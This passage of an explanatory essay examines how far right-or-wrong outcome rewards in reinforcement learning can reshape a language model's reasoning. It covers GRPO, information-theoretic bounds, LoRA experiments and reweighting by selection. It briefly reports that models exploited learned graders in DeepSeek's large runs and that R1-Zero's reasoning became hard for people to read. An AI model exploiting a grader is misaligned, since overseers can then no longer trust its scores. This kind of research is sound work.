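# How much can sparse outcome rewards reshape a language model's reasoning?

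## How outcome-only reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before it gives an answer. On a competition mathematics problem, it may write thousands of words of attempts, checks and fresh starts before a one-line result. Developers get models to reason at this length largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program checks the results, and an update rule makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer and does not grade the chain of thought.

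Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already writes fluently. Pretraining, the long first stage, runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly human-written text and has it predict each token from the ones before. At every position the procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Over a whole text the loss is

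$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. A text of 10,000 tokens yields 10,000 corrections, and each one names the token that should have come next. Supervised fine-tuning, which often follows, applies the same loss to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked solutions. The model as it stands when the reinforcement learning begins is the base model.

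Outcome-only training supplies very little feedback per token. Each rollout, a complete attempt at one task from prompt to final answer, earns a single number. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, while its score often records only success or failure.

### Where the reward comes from

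An outcome reward scores only the final result, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes the common methods, in which a program matches a mathematical answer against a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A process reward scores individual reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison, concluded that outcome feedback gets correct final answers with fewer labels, but that process feedback, or some approximation to it, helps when the steps also have to be sound.

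The standard public example of outcome-only training is R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, regardless of the reasoning's content. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned graders for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large runs. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

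### One update, step by step

DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. The procedure takes one prompt and has the current model write a group of rollouts for it. Sampling is random, so the attempts differ. The checker scores each one. The procedure then subtracts the group's mean score from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. What remains is the advantage $A$: how much better a rollout scored than the average for its prompt. The last step changes the weights along the policy gradient,

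$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ A(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, $J$ the expected reward that training tries to raise, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and rollouts.

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry shows how much more or less likely a small increase in that weight would make the token. A rollout's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability and the gradient of that log-probability are both sums over tokens. The advantage multiplies the whole gradient sum, so the update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens in the contexts where they appeared if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Each step averages over many rollouts,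 and RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* compares the result to a net vote across the batch.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula with the raw reward in place of the advantage. A failed rollout then has reward 0 and contributes nothing to the update. Subtracting the mean reward makes the update lower the probability of a failed rollout's tokens. This does not change the update's average direction, but it removes a good deal of noise.

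Suppose the model writes 8 rollouts for a problem and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The two sides balance, since two pushes of 1.73 equal six of 0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that they do so for any mix of right and wrong answers. Mroueh gives the general formulas: with a pass rate of $p$, meaning the probability that one rollout on the task succeeds, a correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight, with the observed share of correct rollouts standing in for $p$, they yield these values:

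| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. In the top and bottom rows, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that step, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) stress in *F-GRPO*. By their formula, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries produces a group of eight with both successes and failures only about 8% of the time.

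Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments that subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, this gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The ratio within the group is still three to one, because the division only changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

GRPO also restrains changes to the model in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single round of updates gains from moving a token's probability away from its value at sampling time. A separate penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference model. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) keeps both, while Morris and colleagues dropped the penalty in part of their work. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI gave the penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. The penalty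 therefore slowed drift within each 400-step stretch, but after the first stretch it no longer tied the model to its starting point.

That run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Thinking Machines puts the total at 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run and up to 65,536 towards the end.

### One multiplier for every token

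*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same credit, whatever that step contributed to the result. In the example, a correct rollout may contain a false lead, a mistake that the model later caught, some filler, and the substitution that solved the problem, and all of these get +1.73. A wrong rollout may contain nine sound steps and one bad one, and all ten get −0.58.

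Repetition corrects some of this. A stock phrase that occurs in all eight rollouts is pushed up twice and down six times, which roughly cancels. The substitution that occurs only in the two correct rollouts gets a total push of +3.46. Morris and colleagues make the general point that features linked to the reward accumulate over many fresh samples while unrelated ones cancel out. But a useless habit that happens to occur in just those two rollouts also gets +3.46 on that step, and only later samples can correct the mistake.

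The chain of thought changes even though nobody scores it, because the update acts on every token in a rollout. The final answer may take up ten of those tokens and the reasoning ten thousand. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer over training, although the reward had no term for length. The model also checked its work more, tried more alternative approaches, and began mixing English and Chinese within a single chain of thought.

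### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

The dispute over how much such training can change a model turns on amounts of information, and the unit is the bit. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin, where heads and tails are equally likely. A two-headed coin carries none, since everyone knows the result beforehand. Entropy is the average information per toss, and for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ it is

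$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a coin flip is 1 bit when the probability of heads is $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.25$ it is 0.81 bits, because the result is easier to guess. A right-or-wrong reward is like a coin flip where $p$ is the pass rate, so its entropy, the reward entropy, is at most one bit per rollout. The argument that outcome rewards can do little is based on this limit.

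Entropy measures the uncertainty in one distribution, whereas KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution $P$ and an old one $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A coin bent to land heads three times in four has a divergence from a fair coin of $0.75 \log_2 1.5 + 0.25 \log_2 0.5$, or about 0.19 bits per toss. This is also the average number of extra bits per toss needed to record the bent coin's results with a code designed for the fair coin. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The measure is not symmetrical, and it becomes infinite if the new coin can land in a way that the old one never could.

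For language models, the two distributions are usually the trained model's and the base model's probabilities over text. Divergence adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.01 bits per token comes to 100 bits over a 10,000-token chain of thought. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per rollout.

### Reweighting and rewriting

Training can change reasoning in two ways. Reweighting changes how often the model uses patterns that the base model already samples. For example, training might increase how often the model goes back to check its arithmetic from one rollout in four to nine in ten. Rewriting produces patterns that the base model would not sample in any feasible number of rollouts, such as a method of proof or a private shorthand.

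Mroueh derives the best policy that GRPO could reach on a prompt if it could set the probability of each rollout separately. This policy only reweights the reference model's rollouts, multiplying the probability of every correct rollout by one factor and that of every wrong rollout by a smaller one. Two correct solutions therefore keep the same relative probability, and a rollout with probability zero stays at zero. A real network cannot set these probabilities separately because they all depend on the same weights, so an update that changes the probability of one rollout also changes others, including some that the network has never sampled.

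The two words describe the ends of a scale, because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability, however small. A pattern that appears in one rollout per million would appear about five times in a run of R1-Zero's size, if any of the questions could prompt it. One that appears once in a trillion rollouts would almost certainly never appear unless training first made it more likely. KL divergence measures how far training shifts the model's output distribution. Counting only whether the pattern is present, raising its frequency from a quarter of rollouts to half is a shift of about 0.2 bits, while raising it from one in a million to half is a shift of about 9 bits.

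Plyusov and colleagues consider it an open question how far outcome rewards can change a model's reasoning, and whether long training runs can achieve changes that short ones cannot. They describe one body of work that finds training sharpens the base model's existing abilities, and another that finds prolonged training extends them.

How far outcome rewards can reshape reasoning affects whether people will still be able to read what these models write. A base model's reasoning patterns come mostly from human text, so they should stay fairly legible if training only reweights them. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations, partly in the hope of better, "non-human-like" reasoning, and the model's text became hard to read. For its successor, R1, the company started from examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.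 The effect of outcome rewards also matters for a model's aims. If the rewards mostly select among dispositions learned in pretraining, the trained model's aims will owe much to human writing. The more the rewards can change those dispositions, the more its aims may depend on whatever the checker rewarded.

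## The case that an outcome reward carries too few bits to rewrite reasoning

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout. Some researchers conclude that this is too little information to teach a model new reasoning patterns, and that outcome-only training can only bring out patterns the base model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* sets out this view before answering it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the training to "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025).

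Karpathy gives the example of a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer in three. The update rewards every step in those three attempts, including the wrong turns, whereas a person would go back over a solution and work out which parts had gone well. Karpathy still thinks the method improves on imitation, because it lets a model find solutions that a human might never come up with. He objects both to how little feedback the model gets and to how crudely that feedback is spread over the tokens, but the bit argument concerns only the amount.

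### Deriving the one-bit limit

John Schulman derives the limit for Thinking Machines. Suppose that a model attempts a task without knowing which answers the checker will accept, and let $R$ stand for that unknown scoring rule. The model produces its rollout $y$ from its own weights and some random numbers. It has no access to $R$ while it writes, so the text contains no new information about $R$. Anything new has to come in through the score. The policy-gradient update for the rollout is

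$$g = A\,s, \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the list $s$ depends only on the model, the prompt and the model's own text.

Mutual information, written $I(g;R)$, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the current weights and the training history,

$$I(g;R) \;\le\; I\big((s,A);R\big) \;=\; I(A;R \mid s) \;\le\; H(A)$$

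The first step uses the data processing inequality, which says that no calculation can add information about $R$ that its inputs lacked. The equality holds because $s$ is independent of $R$, so by itself it gives no information about $R$. The last step holds because no quantity can convey more information than its entropy. With a right-or-wrong score and a fixed baseline, the advantage takes only two values, so its entropy is the reward entropy $H(p)$.

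That entropy averages over two very unequal events when the pass rate is low:

| Pass rate | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

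A model that fails almost every time learns almost nothing from one more failure. A model that succeeds 99 times in 100 receives an average of only 0.08 bits per rollout, the same as one that fails 99 times in 100.

Several rollouts on one prompt supply fewer bits than the sum of their separate limits. Suppose a mathematics problem has one correct answer and 32 rollouts end in five different answers. The scores can come out in only six ways, because either one of the five answers is right or none is. The whole group therefore supplies at most $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that formalises the debate over Schulman's claim, proves that a group of $K$ rollouts with $M$ distinct final answers supplies at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits. Since $M$ cannot exceed $K$, the limit is never above $\log_2(K+1)$, which is about 5 bits for 32 rollouts.

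Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning* gives a related limit. According to Lu's *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* (2025), Li's limit is $\log_2$ of the batch size, in bits per rollout, when a single advantage multiplies the whole rollout. One step of R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts, so the limit there is 9 bits per rollout. The one-bit limit is tighter for right-or-wrong rewards, but neither limit rises with the size of the network.

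### Budgets for whole training runs

Thinking Machines calculates this limit for one of its own runs, which used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions, with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the total is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. At the same rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supply at most about 0.67 megabytes, roughly the size of a fairly long novel in plain text.

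Both figures are high estimates, because the calculation uses a pass rate of one half throughout and leaves out the overlap between rollouts on the same prompt. With the group limit from *sft v rl*, the MATH run supplies at most about 50,000 bits. The same calculation for R1-Zero gives about 1.4 million bits, or 0.17 megabytes, though it does not strictly apply to the coding problems in that run, because two different programs can both be correct.

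In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares these amounts with the information a model gains from pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits without knowing which tokens are common, and about 11 bits given their overall frequencies. A model that has already seen a lot of text can infer most of this information from context, so Ord estimates that each token adds about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

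For reinforcement learning, he assumes that long reasoning typically takes more than 10,000 tokens per rollout, since DeepSeek's R1 averaged about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. One bit spread over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. Some longer tasks, such as software work that takes a person an hour or more, may need a million tokens per attempt, which would widen the gap to a factor of about three million.

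The size of the gap depends heavily on how many bits per token a model is assumed to store. Ord checks his figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ weights and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. At 30 bits per weight, that gives 3 bits of capacity per token. But Thinking Machines cites a measurement that networks store only about 2 bits per weight, which would give GPT-4 0.2 bits per token. In the Karpathy interview, Patel gives a lower figure for a smaller model. Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per token at 16 bits per weight, and less than 0.01 at 2 bits per weight.

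If we count only the information the network can retain, pretraining's advantage per token over a 10,000-token rollout could be closer to 100-fold than 30,000-fold. Pretraining still supplies more, because even the lowest of these estimates is higher than what a single outcome reward could supply per token.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in pretraining concerns details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

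### From few bits to reweighting

A small budget shows that outcome rewards supply information slowly, but it does not yet show that they can only reweight. Patel takes that further step in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where he splits the efficiency of training into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

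A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Long rollouts reduce the first factor, samples per FLOP, because each sample takes more computation. Patel is concerned with the second factor, bits per sample, which depends on the pass rate.

His example is an untrained model continuing the words "The sky is". In supervised learning, training supplies the right token, "blue", and strengthens whatever would have led to it. If the model had given "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000, the label provides 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a token such as "halcyon", and the feedback is only that it was wrong. The average information per guess is then about 0.00018 bits, about 90,000 times less. The updates are also erratic, because most batches contain no success and an occasional one contains a single success with a very large effect.

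Patel plots the two kinds of training against the pass rate on a logarithmic scale, assuming that each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computation. On this scale, the range where rewards are informative shrinks to a narrow strip near the end of training. Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay disputed the assumption. They argued that scaling laws, the measured relations between computation and performance, describe losses or error rates and give little information about pass rates. If going from 90% to 99% takes as much computation as getting to 90%, much more of reinforcement learning happens in the informative range. This is a good objection to the chart, although one of the critics accepted the broader point that on hard tasks the pass rate stays very low for most of training.

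Patel uses this analysis to explain why outcome training seems to elicit abilities already latent in the pretrained model. When the base model rarely succeeds, the reward supplies almost no information, so training can make progress only where the model often succeeds, and the reasoning behind those successes must already be among its samples. He also uses the idea to explain why models that excel at coding competitions still leave obvious bugs in ordinary software. Training reinforces shortcuts that fit one type of problem because they appear in the samples and earn rewards. A more general method of stepping back and thinking the problem through is so unlikely in any one rollout that training never reinforces it.

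This explanation depends mainly on the scarcity of successful examples of a new reasoning pattern, rather than on the total number of bits. Suppose the base model would produce a pattern once in a trillion rollouts. Singling it out from everything else the model might write takes $\log_2 10^{12}$, or about 40 bits, and R1-Zero's bit budget was over 100,000 times larger. But a run of R1-Zero's size would almost certainly never sample the pattern. The case for reweighting therefore depends on the assumption that nothing makes the pattern more common before it first earns a reward.

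Patel names one exception, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which he regards as a newly discovered strategy. He points out that AlphaGo used an unusual amount of computation for its time and that it trained against itself, which keeps the success rate near one half, where a win or a loss is most informative.

Ord thinks that reinforcement learning, despite its low bit rate, can take a model far beyond human ability in a narrow area, which is a deeper change than the reweighting argument allows. He expects the scarcity of information to limit the model's breadth instead. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining on all kinds of text, by contrast, gave models abilities that their developers had not planned. Ord hypothesizes that such unplanned abilities will become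 rarer as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### The prediction about small adapters

If outcome rewards supply so few bits, a very small part of the network should be able to hold everything the model learns from them. Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines tested this prediction with LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix $W$ the model uses

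$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices (this $A$ is not the advantage), $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank is the number of columns in $B$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers and a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192. Across the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits each they could store 6 million bits, nearly twenty times the 320,000 that the MATH run could supply.

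The team trained this model on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It chose the Llama base model because Qwen models had been pretrained on data meant to improve their mathematics, which would make it harder to tell what reinforcement learning had added. The team tried a range of learning rates for each adapter size and compared the best results. Adapters of rank 1 matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs.

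A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder problem set, with rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens. Adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves and similar results on AIME problems. Both kinds of training led the models to backtrack, check their work and write longer chains of thought.

In supervised training on large sets of worked examples, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity. This contrast is the study's best evidence for the bit argument. Thinking Machines also predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but did not attempt a run of that size.

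Rank 1 may also succeed because the base model already has the skill, in which case a small update could be enough to bring it out, however much information the reward carries. In a Stanford student report, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density* (2026), Gernitis tried to separate the explanations by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with one score per rollout, one score per reasoning step, or one score per token from a larger teacher model. If capacity has to match the information supplied, the denser rewards should need larger adapters. Gernitis tested each kind of reward with five adapter ranks and with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 54 runs.

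Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with every reward:

| Reward | Rank-1 accuracy | Full fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| One score per reasoning step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| One score per token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The base model had scored 37.5%. Gernitis concludes that the capacity prediction is false and that optimisation dynamics determine how large an adapter must be.

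The experiment was too small to support such a firm conclusion. Each run had only 100 steps of 16 rollouts, and each accuracy figure rests on 100 test problems. Even with every token scored, a run produced at most 2.5 million scores, which may not have held more information than a rank-1 adapter could store. A decisive test would have to continue until the dense reward supplied more information than the smallest adapter could hold. Still, the result weakens the LoRA evidence. A rank-1 adapter can succeed even where the one-bit limit does not apply, so its success with outcome rewards does not show that the limit is the reason.

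### Objections and replies

Researchers argued about Schulman's claim on Twitter, and *sft v rl* collects several of the exchanges. Rishabh Agarwal objected that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The table of pass rates supports his objection, since the rarer success is worth 20 bits and the more common one 3.3. GRPO also accounts for rarity to some extent, since it gives a lone success in a group a larger advantage than one of many.

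A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits, but it takes about a million rollouts to find, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per rollout. Ahmad Beirami compared this with supervised examples. An expert who provides the rare solution supplies the same 20 bits in a single example, because someone else has already done the searching. If the developers have to find that example by sampling from the model, the average is again below one bit per rollout.

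Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated whether the gradient avoids the limit. The reward is a single number, but it scales an update that has an entry for every weight, possibly billions in all. The reply is that the training program could compute all those entries before the checker ran. With a right-or-wrong score and a fixed baseline, the rollout has only two possible updates, one for success and one for failure, and the score selects between them. Because the entries can be computed without the score, they add nothing to what the model can learn about the scoring rule.

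Another objection is that a reward carries far less information than a supervised label only when there are many possible answers, so that each failure rules out very little. When a question has only two possible answers, finding out that one is wrong identifies the other, so a reward carries as much information as a label. A reader of Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay worked out a case in which the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the correct answer provides 1.49 bits on average, while guessing and learning only whether the guess was right provides 0.91 bits, a modest disadvantage. For a single answer, a reward never carries more information than a label, because anyone who sees the correct answer can also tell whether the guess was right. Patel's essay is therefore mistaken in suggesting that rewards carry more once the pass rate exceeds one half.

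The limit also depends on the form of the reward. A score with many possible values can carry more than one bit, and Susan Zhang pointed out that developers can score intermediate steps or tokens. A reward stored as a 32-bit number would raise the ceiling to 32 bits per rollout, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. His doubt seems reasonable for a score such as the share of tests a program passes, where many of the possible values would mean nearly the same thing.

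Tool use raises a deeper problem for the derivation, which assumes that the model writes the whole rollout without learning any of the task's hidden facts. A coding model that runs its program and reads an error message gets outside information about the task. The message becomes part of the rollout, so the list $s$ is no longer independent of the scoring rule, and $H(A)$ limits only the information that the score adds to the rollout. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes poor use of the information in the message, because one advantage still multiplies everything the model wrote after reading it. Thinking Machines restricts the one-bit claim to policy-gradient methods and notes that other kinds of reinforcement learning, which train a model to predict what it will observe, could extract more.

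The last objection is that Shannon information, the kind that entropy measures, may be the wrong quantity because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The product of two large prime numbers determines both factors, so such an observer who knew the product would learn nothing from seeing the factors, although a real computer might need years to find them. Some researchers therefore use the term "usable information" for what an observer with limited computing power can extract.

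A rollout is like the two factors. The model's weights and random numbers determine every token, so the rollout contains no Shannon information about the task. But the model needed a lot of computation to reach the solution, and rewarding the rollout reduces the computation needed next time. The bound may therefore understate how much usable information the model gains from a one-bit outcome reward, though the objection includes no measurement of the difference.

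### What the bound does not limit

The derivation limits how much an update can reveal about the scoring rule, but not how large the update can be. If the starting weights, the prompts and the random numbers are fixed, a run that produces $N$ right-or-wrong scores can end in at most $2^N$ different models, because the scores can occur in at most $2^N$ different sequences. The distance of each model from the starting point depends on the learning rate, the gradients and the number of steps, and a single bit can decide between two very different models.

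Each of Gernitis's outcome runs had 1,600 rollouts, so the rewards supplied at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. Accuracy still rose by more than 17 percentage points in the runs with full fine-tuning. Gernitis interprets the gain as reweighting, which needs no new reasoning patterns. Before training, the base model had solved 53.5% of problems at least once in four sampled attempts, in a separate test with longer answers. After training, it solved about that share with a single answer. Experiments with updates of only a few bytes show that very small changes to the weights can also change performance considerably.

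Some people extend the bit argument from skills to the character of the finished model. Suppose that pretraining gives one scored event per token, reinforcement learning gives one per thousand tokens, and a token takes the same computation in both. Reinforcement learning would then need 99.9% of the total computation to supply as many scored events as pretraining. By this count, pretraining shapes the resulting mind much more than its share of computation suggests, even when reinforcement learning takes up over half the total. The proponent of this method concedes that it probably overstates the ratio. Another participant in the same online discussion thought that it understated the gap, because a token of pretraining also carries more information than a token's share of a reward.

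The reply in that discussion was that post-training must have had a large effect, because current language models have noticeably different personas and code much better than one would expect from imitating the training text. This is a fair answer to an argument from counting, because the number of scored events does not determine how much each one changes the model. It is weaker evidence about outcome rewards in particular, since developers also use supervised fine-tuning and other kinds of feedback after pretraining, and a distinctive persona could come from any of them.

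## How selection by reward changes what a model writes

Outcome-only training selects successful rollouts, and the mathematics of selection explains why this mostly reweights reasoning patterns that the base model already has.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many methods train a model to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single prompt, the objective is

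$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ stands for the base model's probabilities over rollouts, $\pi$ for the trained model's, $r(y)$ for the reward of rollout $y$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. If training could set the probability of each rollout separately, the best choice would be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

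where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A rollout's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$, a change known as an exponential tilt.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this by rewriting the objective as $J(\pi) = \beta\,[\ln Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)]$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same interpretation to training with verifiable rewards.

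With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4, which raises a pass rate of 25% to 71%. With R1-Zero's penalty weight of $\beta = 0.001$, the factor would be $e^{1000}$, so the best policy would almost never write a wrong answer.

As in Mroueh's result for GRPO, a rollout with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. But language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If the only correct rollout had a probability of one in a trillion, a factor of $e^{1000}$ would still put nearly all of the trained model's probability on it. The formula describes the best policy, but training may be unable to reach it, because training can reinforce only the rollouts that the model samples.

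### How far selecting successes moves a model

Suppose that training removes every wrong rollout and keeps the correct ones in their old proportions. With a pass rate of $p$, each correct rollout's probability rises from $\pi_0(y)$ to $\pi_0(y)/p$. The KL divergence from the base model is then

$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \frac{\pi_0(y)}{p} \log_2 \frac{\pi_0(y)/p}{\pi_0(y)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

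The logarithm is the same for every correct rollout, and its weights add up to one, so raising the pass rate on a prompt from 25% to 100% moves the distribution by exactly 2 bits. A single success at a 25% pass rate also carries 2 bits of information.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, show that no other distribution that always succeeds is closer to the base model. For a target pass rate $\mu$ below 100%, Dymetman gives the smallest possible shift, which in bits is

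$$\mu \log_2 \frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu) \log_2 \frac{1-\mu}{1-p}$$

| Pass rate before training | Bits to reach 90% | Bits to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.5 | 19.9 |

By the same formula, R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 required an average shift of at least 1.4 bits per problem. These shifts are totals for a whole rollout. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought, 2 bits averages 0.0002 bits per token, so a model could become much more accurate while its writing stayed, token for token, very close to the base model's.

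### How a rare pattern spreads

Suppose a reasoning pattern, such as checking a result by a second method, appears in 1 of 1,000 rollouts. Rollouts with the pattern succeed 60% of the time, and all others succeed 30% of the time. In a full round of selection, the developers sample rollouts on new problems, keep only the correct ones, and train the model until the pattern is as common in its output as in the rollouts they kept.

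Out of a million rollouts, 1,000 use the pattern and 600 of them succeed. Of the other 999,000, 299,700 succeed. The pattern's share rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and its odds double because its success rate is twice that of the rest. If both success rates stay the same, the odds double again in every round:

| Rounds of selection | Rollouts with the pattern | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.0% |
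| 5 | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 59.1% |

In this example, the base model had the skill from the start, and selection only made it common. Someone who watched only the pass rate could mistake this for the sudden discovery of a new skill, because the rate barely changes for five rounds and then rises rapidly.

By the same arithmetic, a pattern that appears once in a billion rollouts would need about 30 rounds to reach half of them. But selection can't act on the pattern until it appears, and only about one in 190 runs like R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts each, would sample it at all. The number of rounds needed to make a pattern common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of rollouts needed to find the first example grows in direct proportion to its rarity. This difference is the strongest support for the view that outcome rewards change reasoning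 very little.

### Parity and rare chains of thought

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) built a task to follow this doubling. The input is a list of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, called the parity. This product is very hard for neural networks to learn in a single step, but easy to learn as a chain of thought that multiplies in one number at a time. The team trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture in which 25% of the examples showed the whole chain and the rest gave only the answer.

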